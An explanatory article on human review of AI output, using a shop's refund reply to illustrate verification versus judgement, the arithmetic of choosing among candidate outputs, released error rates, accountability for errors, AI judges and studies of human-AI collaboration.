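# Human evaluators of AI output and accountability for AI errors

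## What does a human evaluator of AI output do?

A human evaluator of AI output chooses among, checks, corrects or approves an AI system's work before anyone uses it. Organisations use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft letters, summarise contracts, extract figures from documents and write software. The models work quickly and write fluently, but some of what they produce is wrong, so many organisations have a member of staff review the output before it reaches its recipient. Engineers and regulators call this arrangement a human in the loop.

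Human review raises the practical questions of how much it improves the work that goes out and who is accountable when a bad output gets through anyway. The answers depend on each other because checking costs money, and a company has less reason to pay for it when someone else bears the cost of errors.

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave action. In machine learning, people supply feedback that engineers use to train a model, for instance when an AI company pays raters to say which of two answers they prefer. Paid raters shape how a model writes in general, and they never see the letter it will write for a particular firm next year. The people who matter for quality and blame at that firm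 are its own staff, who decide about outputs that customers or colleagues are going to receive. From here on, "evaluator" and "reviewer" both mean a person in that position. (The roles can overlap, since a firm's staff may correct outputs that later serve as training data.)

### A refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online homeware shop to ask for a refund on an £80 lamp. The lamp arrived while she was abroad, and when she opened the box five weeks later, she found the base cracked. The shop refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery.

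The shop's support software includes a language model, which drafts a reply. Zendesk, which sells such software, offers a similar tool called auto assist. According to Zendesk, the tool bases its suggestions on a written procedure the firm supplies. If no procedure fits the request, it uses the firm's public help articles, and if none of those fit, similar requests that staff have already handled. A mistake in an old reply or an outdated help article can therefore reappear in a new draft. The draft for the lamp contains an apology and a promise to return £80 to the customer's card within three working days, but it doesn't mention the 30-day limit.

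An employee on the support desk now opens the request. The software may offer her more than one version of the reply, called candidates, such as a full refund, a replacement lamp and a credit note. Selection means picking the best candidate or, more simply, deciding whether a single draft is good enough to send. How much selection can improve quality depends on how good the candidates are and how well she can judge which is better.

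Besides choosing a version, the evaluator must verify the facts in it, including the price, the delivery date and the number of days a card refund takes. She must also judge whether the reply is fit for its purpose. An accurate reply may still be unsuitable, for example if it reads as curt to a customer who is already annoyed. If a refund takes five working days and the draft says otherwise, she corrects the draft before approving it. If she has no authority to waive the 30-day limit, she escalates the request to someone who does.

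According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, an employee must approve each of the tool's suggestions before it goes to the customer, who does not know that an AI was involved. Approved replies go out under the employee's name, and Zendesk tells staff to always review them. Webex, which sells a similar assistant, tells staff to verify that the information is appropriate before sharing it, and lets them edit the text or use it as it is. An employee can still click "approve" in about a second without reading the draft. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny automation bias.

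Approving a reply and approving the action it promises can be separate steps, since sending a reply that promises £80 does not pay the £80. More and more firms let the AI make the payment too, as an "agent", a system that carries out a task by itself using other software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for developers, shows how to make an agent stop before it cancels an order and wait until a person approves or rejects the step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed too many times, such as by repeatedly misunderstanding the customer, or when the action is risky, such as a large refund. The handover for risky actions is meant to last until the firm is more confident in the agent.

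The shop can measure its evaluator's performance by her catch rate, the share of bad outputs that she rejects, and her false rejection rate, the share of good outputs that she rejects. The released error rate, the share of bad outputs among those released, also depends on how many of the model's drafts are bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model drafts 100 replies and 10 are bad. If she rejects 8 of the bad replies and 9 of the 90 good ones, her catch rate is 80% and her false rejection rate is 10%. The shop sends the other 83 replies as drafted, and 2 of them are bad, so the released error rate is about 2.4%. If a worse model produced 50 bad drafts in every 100 and her two rates stayed the same, she would release 55 replies, 10 of them bad, and the released error rate would be about 18%.

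### Verification and judgement

Checking the price of the lamp is a different kind of task from deciding whether to waive the deadline. Frederickson draws this distinction in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, an abstract for the 2026 European conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics research. Evidence synthesis means finding all the studies on a medical question and combining their results, and AI now does some of the sorting and extracting. For each decision in the common tasks, Frederickson asked whether the person was comparing an output with a target that somebody had already specified, which is verification, or choosing the target, which is judgement.

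An evaluator verifies AI output by confirming that the AI copied a number correctly from a study, or that a study meets a stated criterion for inclusion. Deciding whether to include a borderline study requires judgement. A reviewer who keeps every doubtful study will miss few relevant ones but read many irrelevant ones, while a stricter reviewer will read fewer irrelevant studies but miss more relevant ones. The better choice depends on the review's purpose. A search for any sign of a rare side effect should probably keep the doubtful studies, while a quick overview might not need them. Frederickson finds the same problem in deciding whether the patients in two studies are similar enough to compare, and in merging results that studies measured differently, where including more results makes the set less comparable.

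Adding another reviewer therefore does not solve a judgement problem unless someone makes the decision rule and the trade-off explicit. Even careful reviewers will disagree if they have different trade-offs in mind, and agreement between reviewers who share an unstated trade-off doesn't show that it was the right one. For the same reason, Frederickson objects to treating an AI's agreement with human reviewers as proof that its output is valid. The analysis establishes that people confuse two jobs that go by the same name, but it is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often this leads to a bad review.

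In the refund case, the employee can verify the £80 and the delivery date against the order record, and can also verify that the customer missed the deadline. Whether to pay the customer anyway is a judgement. Refusing late claims saves the shop money but loses it some customers. Without guidance, the employee will decide by temperament, and a colleague may decide differently.

The shop can address that by writing a rule, for instance that staff may waive the limit by up to a week on orders under £100. Whoever writes the rule then makes the judgement, and the employee goes back to verifying. She checks that five weeks is 35 days, which is within a week of the 30-day limit, and that the lamp cost £80, so she may pay. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results produced by an AI, follows the same order. A person states the claims and the conditions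 for accepting them before any check runs. Published default rules, also set in advance, settle how to read any remaining ambiguities, so that nobody can pick the reading that is easiest to confirm. Where one reading of a claim could be true and another false, the framework checks both as separate claims, and a person looks at the result.

People can delegate judgement to machines, as well as verification. OpenAI's guide to building agents lists refund approval among the decisions that involve nuanced judgement, and recommends such work as a good use for an AI agent. But somebody at a shop that uses an agent this way still has to decide what counts as a good refund decision, or nobody there can tell whether the agent is making them.

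### Why checking can cost as much as producing

Checking the price takes a few seconds because the order record is on the same screen. The software can help the employee check other facts. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* describes how the employee can view the rationale for a suggestion and open the help article or earlier request behind it. This makes it easy to see whether the draft matches its source, but is less help in noticing that the tool should have used a different source.

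Now suppose the customer has written eleven emails over two months and, according to the software's summary, first mentioned the damage after the deadline. If the summary is wrong, the shop is about to refuse a refund it owes. The only way to be sure is to read the earlier emails, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. Huyen argues in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that anyone can see that a book summary is bad if it is gibberish, but you might have to read the book to validate a coherent one.

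Clumsy writing in a junior colleague's letter often shows that they were out of their depth, but a language model's errors are harder to notice because it writes with the same polish whether or not it has the facts right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which is about scientific papers, distinguishes the plausibility that generation produces from the reliability that a checker needs to establish, which can't be done by inspecting the surface of the text.

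Checking longer work takes more than looking things up. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes what a person must do to check research delegated almost entirely to AI agents. They have to work out for themselves what computation should have happened, compare each step of the actual one against it, and decide whether each difference is a harmless variation or a mistake. An evaluator who receives finished work has to build from nothing the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves. To find subtle faults in an experiment's code, they need the same expertise as someone who could have written it.

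The cost of checking varies by task. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, compares document tasks from financial firms and argues that a tool pays for itself when checking its output costs much less than producing it, even if a person reviews everything. Extracting set fields from a document is one such task. The tool doesn't pay for itself in work that is heavy on judgement, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Ahuja measured how much output would need review but did not time any reviewers, so the claim about costs is an argument rather than a finding. It fits the refund desk well enough, where checking the price is quick and checking the email history is slow.

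### Before release, by sample, and after release

The shop doesn't have to read every draft. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, describes a range of arrangements. A person can approve every action the AI proposes, or the AI can stop for approval only at significant or critical steps. The AI can also work without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA advises requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments, and the refund reply involves both. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything becomes impractical at scale, so firms have to choose what people oversee.

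Full review before release gives every customer some protection, but it delays replies and adds wages. Reviewing a sample is cheaper. Checking more outputs gives you more confidence in the result but costs more, and spot-checking will miss some failures. Huyen describes this trade-off for automated checks, and it also applies to human review. If the employee reads one reply in twenty, she can estimate how often the drafts are wrong, which is useful to her manager, but this doesn't protect a customer whose bad reply was among the other nineteen.

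A firm can also choose which outputs to review by risk instead of sampling at random. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a system that accepts high-confidence values without review, sends uncertain ones to a person, and hides suggestions that are probably wrong from reviewers. The automation rate is the share of tasks whose output goes out without human review. To raise it safely, a firm needs some signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. Without one, as Ahuja points out, a reviewer has no basis for skipping any outputs.

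Monitoring begins once the replies have gone out. The shop can watch complaints, reopened requests and the total it pays in refunds, and it might discover that it promised hundreds of customers three working days when the bank takes five. It can then fix the help article that the drafts drew on, but it can't unsend the replies. NIST, the US standards institute, considers this kind of monitoring crucial because AI systems behave variably and can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Methods are still immature. When NIST (2026) collected current practice from workshops and published research, it recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor these systems.

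### Who answers for a wrong reply

The refund reply involves a vendor, a deployer and an employee. The vendor develops or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to its customers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls the vendor the "provider" and includes companies that have someone else build a system but market it under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The homeware shop is a deployer, and it would also be the vendor if it had built the software itself. There may be more than one vendor, since the firm that sells the support software may rent the language model from another company.

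The deployer also divides responsibility among its own staff. IMDA's guidance describes how PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, runs a system that drafts parts of internal reports. The project owner is accountable for appropriate use and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists review and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The specialist who approves a draft therefore shares responsibility with the others.

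Suppose the employee sends the lamp reply unchanged and the customer, counting on her £80 within three days, overdraws her account. The model contributed to the error by generating the sentence, the shop by leaving an outdated help article online, and the employee by approving the draft without checking the figure. The customer might never learn how much each contributed.

Accountability is a separate duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, inside or outside an organisation. The head of the support desk may have to explain the mistake to the directors despite never having worked on the reply. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, says that accountability also implies acting after a bad outcome to get a better one next time, which here would mean correcting the help article. The word "responsibility" is ambiguous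 here because, as the OECD notes, people use it for both a moral expectation and a simple causal link.

Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay. It need not fall on whoever contributed most to the error. The vendor whose model produced the false sentence may owe nothing if its contract with the shop excludes such losses, or it may have agreed to cover certain of the shop's losses (an indemnity). IMDA's guidance is that organisations remain accountable, as deployers, for what their agents decide and do, but courts have had to work out for themselves who pays when a company's chatbot misinforms a customer. The name of the employee who approved the draft is at the bottom of the reply, but that does not determine who is liable. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she had the time to check the draft and the authority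 to stop it.

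## How much can choosing among outputs improve quality?

An employee who chooses among several software-written versions of a refund reply can send a good one unedited only if at least one version is good. The chance of that is simple to calculate.

### Whether a good candidate is there

Start with candidates that are simply good or bad. If each one is good with probability p, it is bad with probability 1−p. If the candidates are also independent, so that one bad draft doesn't make the next more likely to be bad, then all N of them are bad with probability (1−p)^N. At least one is therefore good with probability

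1 − (1−p)^N

If a model gives a good reply 30% of the time, a set of five replies will include at least one good one 83% of the time. That is the upper limit on how often the chosen reply can be good, because someone still has to identify a good one. An employee who picks at random from the five will send a good reply 30% of the time, the same as if the model had produced only one.

*GRACE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents produce several answers to the same question about a table of data, and an automatic selector picks one. On 263 questions, a random pick was correct 62.9% of the time, and the selector's pick was correct 66.9% of the time. At least one candidate was correct for 77.6% of the questions, so the selector achieved 4 of the 14.7 percentage points that perfect selection would have added over a random pick.

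When p is tiny, the ceiling stays low even with many candidates. With p at 1%, 32 candidates include a good one only 28% of the time. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows this with image generators. It compares the image that two AI judges picked as the best of eight from a basic model with a single image from a version that had received further training. People found the picked image correct for 69.8% of the prompts and the single image correct for 79.1%. The gap came from prompts that specify where objects should stand, which the basic model rarely got right. Even the best of 32 images fell far short on these prompts. On the other prompts, choosing from eight did as well as the extra training.

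The same arithmetic helps to explain some advice for programmers. A study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reported in the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), recommends inspecting four or five solutions to a common problem, but not spending much effort on extra suggestions for a hard or novel one.

### When quality comes in degrees

Most replies are neither perfect nor useless, so suppose each candidate has a quality score. The scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the candidates differ. The evaluator can't see true quality, so she forms her own scores, which are also normally distributed and have correlation ρ with true quality. If ρ is 1, she ranks the candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, her scores are noise.

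Now take a candidate that she scores z standard deviations above average. Part of its apparent advantage is her own error, so its expected quality is only μ + ρσz. She picks the candidate with the highest score. Call the expected maximum of N standard normal draws m(N). The z of her pick is then m(N) on average, and her expected gain over a random pick is

ρ · σ · m(N)

| Candidates | m(N) | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.9 |
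| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28σ | 0.51σ |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51σ | 0.93σ |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71σ | 1.28σ |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03σ | 1.86σ |

If the shop's drafts average 70 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 who picks from eight will send replies averaging about 77. One with ρ = 0.9 will average about 83. Quadrupling the number of drafts to 32 would raise the weaker evaluator's average only to 80, and she would have four times as much to read.

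A perfect evaluator gains σ·m(N), so ρ is also the share of the possible gain that a real evaluator captures. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) assumes a similar rule, in which the expected quality of the chosen output rises linearly with the quality of the selector, from the candidates' average to the quality of the best candidate.

The formula describes average quality, which is not always the right target. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) contrasts the probability of picking the best item with the expected loss from picking a worse one. The probability suits decisions where anything short of the best is a failure. Expected loss makes more sense for refund replies, because the shop loses almost nothing by sending the second-best one.

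A large σ helps only someone who can discard the failures. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied ideas for new student products priced under $50. A firm develops only its best ideas, and the quality of the best one rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. Measured by customers' willingness to buy, the AI's ideas were better on average than people's and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. They were also more similar to one another. A shop that sends out whatever draft comes first benefits from low variance instead, because every unusually bad draft reaches a customer.

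### Candidates that share their faults

Both formulas assume that candidates are independent, but drafts from one model rarely are. Suppose the model always gets the same 30% of requests right and the other 70% wrong. Its average is still 30%, but five drafts are no better than one. If an outdated help article promises a refund in three days, all five drafts will probably promise it too. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about errors that a model picks up in training, which every sample will reproduce.

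In *GRACE*, each pool held an average of 3.66 usable candidates, of which 2.32 were correct. If errors were independent, a pool of that size would contain a correct answer about 97% of the time. The actual figure was 77.6%, because the candidates tended to be wrong on the same questions.

For graded quality, a correlation of r between the candidates shrinks the spread that the evaluator can exploit from σ to σ√(1−r). This halves the gain from choosing at r = 0.75 and eliminates it at r = 1. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise elevates AI usage*, had 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople write instructions for an image generator and then pick one of the four resulting variants. One task was to copy a picture, and the other was to depart from it as far as possible. The artists wrote better instructions but were no better at picking. On a scale where 1 means identical,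 the four variants had an average similarity of 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, so even a highly skilled evaluator had little to choose between.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling ideas from several vendors' models made the set more diverse, as did giving the model varied personas or constraints. The refund desk might get more from three drafts that each propose a different remedy, such as a refund, a replacement or a store credit, than from ten wordings of the same refund.

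### An evaluator swayed by polish

Suppose that the evaluator's score is the sum of substance and polish, both measured in standard deviations, with polish counted twice. If polish and substance are uncorrelated, her ρ is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and choosing from eight still gains her 0.64σ. But the two can be negatively correlated. For example, a reply that promises the money in three days is nicer to read than an honest one that says the timing depends on the bank. If the correlation is −0.6, her ρ falls to about −0.12, and choosing from eight leaves her 0.18σ worse off than picking at random. Extra candidates then make the result worse, because they make it more likely that she will find a bad reply with enough polish to score highest.

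*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that, across three rounds of rating AI answers, evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Polished writing doesn't always raise ratings. Terwiesch and colleagues suspected that the AI's product ideas were rated well because they were pitched better, so they had an AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style. This hardly changed customers' interest in buying. Polish may hide less in a short product description than in a long answer with references.

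### How close people come to the best available

A direct test would compare the quality of a random pick, the best pick and the person's pick from the same set of candidates. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On each bonus question, a team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and settled on a final answer.

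| Answer | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The players' first answer | 42.8% |
| A random pick of the two AI answers | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than a perfect choice between the two AI answers would have, because they also used their own knowledge. The 81.7% therefore overstates their skill as selectors. When the players didn't know the answer and an AI answered correctly, they picked the right AI answer 83.3% of the time. When the two AIs disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one as the tournament went on, rising from 27.1% to 75.0%.

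Their mistakes followed a pattern. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The features that best predicted a correct AI answer were signs that the explanation understood the question and reasoned coherently. Players were more likely to trust explanations that contained quotations and overlapped with the question's wording. Of the leading predictors, only grounding in evidence appeared on both lists. (The question writers had deliberately aimed at the weak spots of people and of AI, so there was more to gain from combining them than there might be in an office.)

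*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) gives a second comparison with the best available, this time for images. The researchers hand-picked convincing AI images and tested how often people recognised them as fake. For 39 of these images, they later generated 482 more from the same instructions and did not select among them. The hand-picked image fooled people more often than the average new image in 35 of the 39 cases. In 18 cases it fooled them more often than every one of the 11 to 24 new images made from its instructions, compared with about 3 cases expected from random picking. Overall, the picks beat 84% of the new images, which is what a perfect judge would achieve by choosing the best of five or six. The more images the researchers rejected, the less impressive that result is.

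For text, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which people chose between two AI answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher automated correctness score 41 times, or 72%. Under the normality assumptions used above, two scorers with correlation ρ agree on a share 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, so 72% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.64. With so few pairs, the data are compatible with any ρ from 0.3 to 0.8, and the correctness score may be wrong.

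Studies of how people choose between programs can be harder to use as evidence. In *CodeAlignBench* (2025), 30 software developers chose between two AI-written programs that had both passed all the tests. Their choices show which style of code developers prefer, but not whether they would have spotted a bug.

Choosing the best output also requires a definition of "best." *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used two automatic rules, each meant to pick the most human-like reply from the same sets of 20 AI-written replies. The rules picked the same reply 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

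### Approving or rejecting a single output

Often there is only one draft, and the evaluator either releases it or rejects it. Let e be the share of drafts that are bad, c her catch rate and f her false rejection rate. She releases a share e(1−c) of all drafts that are bad and a share (1−e)(1−f) that are good, so

released error rate = e(1−c) / [e(1−c) + (1−e)(1−f)]

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false rejection rate reviews 1,000 drafts from each of two models.

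| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad drafts | 300 | 20 |
| Bad drafts she rejects | 210 | 14 |
| Good drafts she rejects | 70 | 98 |
| Drafts she releases | 720 | 888 |
| Bad drafts she releases | 90 | 6 |
| Released error rate | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Share of rejected drafts that were good | 25% | 87.5% |

In both columns, her review divides the odds of a bad release by three, because (1−c)/(1−f) is 0.3/0.9, but the absolute benefit is very different. With the weaker model, she cuts the error rate from 30% to 12.5%, and three out of four rejections are deserved. With the stronger model, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.7%, and she rejects seven good drafts for every bad one she stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a bad reply harms the shop. If her catch rate fell below her false rejection rate, the released drafts would be worse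 than the raw ones.

The calculation assumes that nobody sends a rejected draft without fixing it, and that correcting drafts introduces no new errors. It also assumes that her two rates stay the same whichever model wrote the drafts. That is doubtful, since a better model's remaining errors may be the ones that are hard to see. If she caught only 30% of the stronger model's errors, the released error rate would be 1.6%, hardly below the 2% she started with.

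### Which outputs are easier to check than to produce

A high ρ or a high catch rate is easier to achieve for some tasks than for others. Ahuja's field extraction takes little effort to check, but Huyen's book summary takes more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) sorts tasks by how many of the decisions are new to the AI and how far a machine can check the result. A program can check code by running tests and mathematics by following a formal proof, but strategy, design and writing need a person's judgement. A routine bug fix is familiar and testable, so the AI can handle it alone. A standard report is just as familiar, but somebody still has to read it. With product strategy, a person must specify what is wanted and check what comes back.

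Liang's model also shows why it is hard to check a long task only at the end. If an AI takes 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. To keep the chance that each stretch of work is right above 80%, a person would have to check every 22 steps. The model is simplified and its numbers are assumed, and an AI that catches its own mistakes would do better. The model also assumes that a check reliably shows whether the work is right. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the developers in *CodeAlignBench* still had preferences between programs that passed every test.

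Liu and colleagues distinguish claims that have a source from the reasoning that connects them. In their example, a senior engineer can check an AI's statement about a piece of software against the documentation, but has no document for checking its opinion that one design is better than another. Some outputs have to be tried before anyone can evaluate them properly. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) had people carry out research ideas, some from people and some from an AI, and then had reviewers score the results. The human ideas scored higher overall when each of the 181 reviews was counted separately, but the difference was not statistically significant when the reviews were averaged for each of the 43 ideas. A manager choosing from a list of proposals sees only the proposals, while these reviewers saw the results and their scores still gave no clear answer.

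A second candidate output can add to the evaluator's work, for example when the outputs are summaries of a legal deposition. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, consider a lawyer with two AI summaries of the same transcript. To choose between them, she has to compare two dense texts that may present the same facts in different words and order, then check both against the transcript.

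Their prototype first uses a language model to extract a list of short factual statements from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The software then marks which facts appear in both summaries, in only one or in neither, and the lawyer can click through to the testimony behind each. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The software flags the citation as insufficient because the transcript supports the $10 million but doesn't contain the words "life insurance", which a lawyer checking only the number would miss.

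Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with lawyers or measure its accuracy, so how much time it saves is unknown. The list of facts also comes from an AI, so an admission on page 212 could be missing from both the list and the two summaries, and the lawyer would see no sign of the omission on the screen. She must also decide what she needs the summary for. In the demonstration, one summary is meant for a quick overview and the other for detailed case review, so the better choice depends on her purpose.

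### Whether AI can do the choosing

If reading the candidates takes the most work, another AI can read them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), AI judges picked from several responses to each question, and a separate AI graded the picks. The picks scored 7.8 points above a single response when the judges chose from 4 candidates, and 17.2 points above when they chose from 40. The gain roughly doubled, as the formula for graded quality predicts. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) found that in 92% of pairs, the majority of five people agreed with an AI evaluator about which ad was more likely to attract clicks.

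Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, explains why such results don't automatically carry over. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Most of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing by GPT-5's scores captured 21% of the possible gain. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

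Landesberg then compared five models on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The two columns roughly match, as they should if the formula is right.

| AI judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The range suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal, and newer models may well do better than these. But the reference scores are stand-ins for quality. How the judge is asked to evaluate answers also matters. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, the share of the gain it captured on the same pairs rose from 21% to 61%. That advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates.

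AI judges also look better when the choice is easy. Adding a deliberately bad answer to the candidates raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling decent answers apart. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI judges were less accurate at finding one sound piece of research work among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing a single pair. To find out whether an AI can choose among refund replies, a firm should therefore test it on several plausible replies to the same customer.

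The AI that selects an output shouldn't also be used to measure how much the selection improved quality. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), one model chose the best of 64 pieces of advice and a second model scored the same choices. The second model's scores showed only 56% of the improvement that the first model's scores had shown. A selector's choices partly reflect its own preferences, and with more candidates it can find outputs that match those preferences more closely. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) identifies some of these preferences. For example, AI evaluators favoured flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

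People have failings too. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found much more unexplained variation in human ratings than in GPT-4o's, partly because people have different preferences. But consistency only helps if the judgments are right. A model that always prefers the reply with the confidently stated date will make the same mistake on every refund.

The newest models also do not reliably select their own best work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on finding formulas that fit scientific data. Within a single attempt, models produced better formulas than the ones they submitted. In a separate test, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose among five of its own final answers. In 60% of cases, another candidate was at least as good as its choice on both measures of quality and better on one.

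By the formula above, an AI can make up for poor judgement by searching far more candidates than a person can. If it searches 10,000, it needs a ρ of only 0.15 to match a perfect human judge who sees two. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025), a theoretical paper about matching people with each other, reaches the opposite conclusion for complex choices. The AI's search of 10,000 gave the better match when a good match depended on ten characteristics or fewer, but meeting two people in person did better when it depended on 150 or more. The result assumes that people accurately judge whose company they enjoy. Assuming such accuracy is reasonable for friendship but less so for refund letters.

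Picking the best candidate is also a different skill from noticing that all of them are bad. The selector in *GRACE* was better at ranking the available answers than at recognising that none was defensible. If five draft replies to a refund request all wrongly promised the money in three days, a selector like that might pick the kindest one instead of rejecting all five.

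## Do people and AI together do better than AI alone?

If one AI can draft the refund reply and another can choose among the drafts, it may be unclear what the shop's employee still adds. Researchers compare the performance of a person working with AI against two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the person with AI must beat both baselines.

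The two comparisons can come out very differently, as the success rates for three tasks show.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Reproducing published research results | 94% | 37% | 91% |

The hotel and bird figures come from a set of experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use as examples. The research figures come from *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. (In that experiment the AI worked with minimal human oversight, so "alone" is only approximately right.)

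In the hotel review task, people did much better with AI's help, but AI alone did better still. In the bird task, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the research task, people gained nothing from using AI, but leaving the work to AI cut the success rate from 91% to 37%.

A firm deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool needs to compare people using AI with people alone. A firm that already uses AI and is considering fewer evaluators needs to compare people using AI with AI alone, since its customers will get the AI's unreviewed output. A lack of synergy isn't enough to justify removing people. The research teams showed no synergy, but only because people did so well without AI.

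### The average across 420 papers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine the results of experiments on people working with generative AI. AI agents find the experiments, extract the results and update the averages as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, each measuring how much better or worse people did with AI on one outcome.

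On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a result for AI alone, so a firm can't use the other results, more than nine in ten, to work out what would happen if it removed the people. In those 54 experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If the quality of refund replies has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is an improvement of 5.3 points, and a g of −0.35 is a loss of 3.5 points. If quality follows a bell curve, a random piece of work by a person with AI is better than one by a person alone about 65% of the time, and better than one by whichever of the two does better alone about 40% of the time.

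Because g has no units, researchers can average results on accuracy, speed and creativity. But the average gives half a standard deviation of speed the same weight as half a standard deviation of accuracy, and few firms would value the two equally.

The loss is unlikely to be a fluke, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18. Its size is less certain, because it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The baseline also has a slight advantage, because it is the better performer, picked after seeing the results, and when the two are close, that may just be the luckier one.

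The results vary widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. They looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its output, and smaller when the participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. These findings are exploratory. The features overlap, and the researchers tested them one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a firm can't assume that dividing the work between people and AI would improve results.

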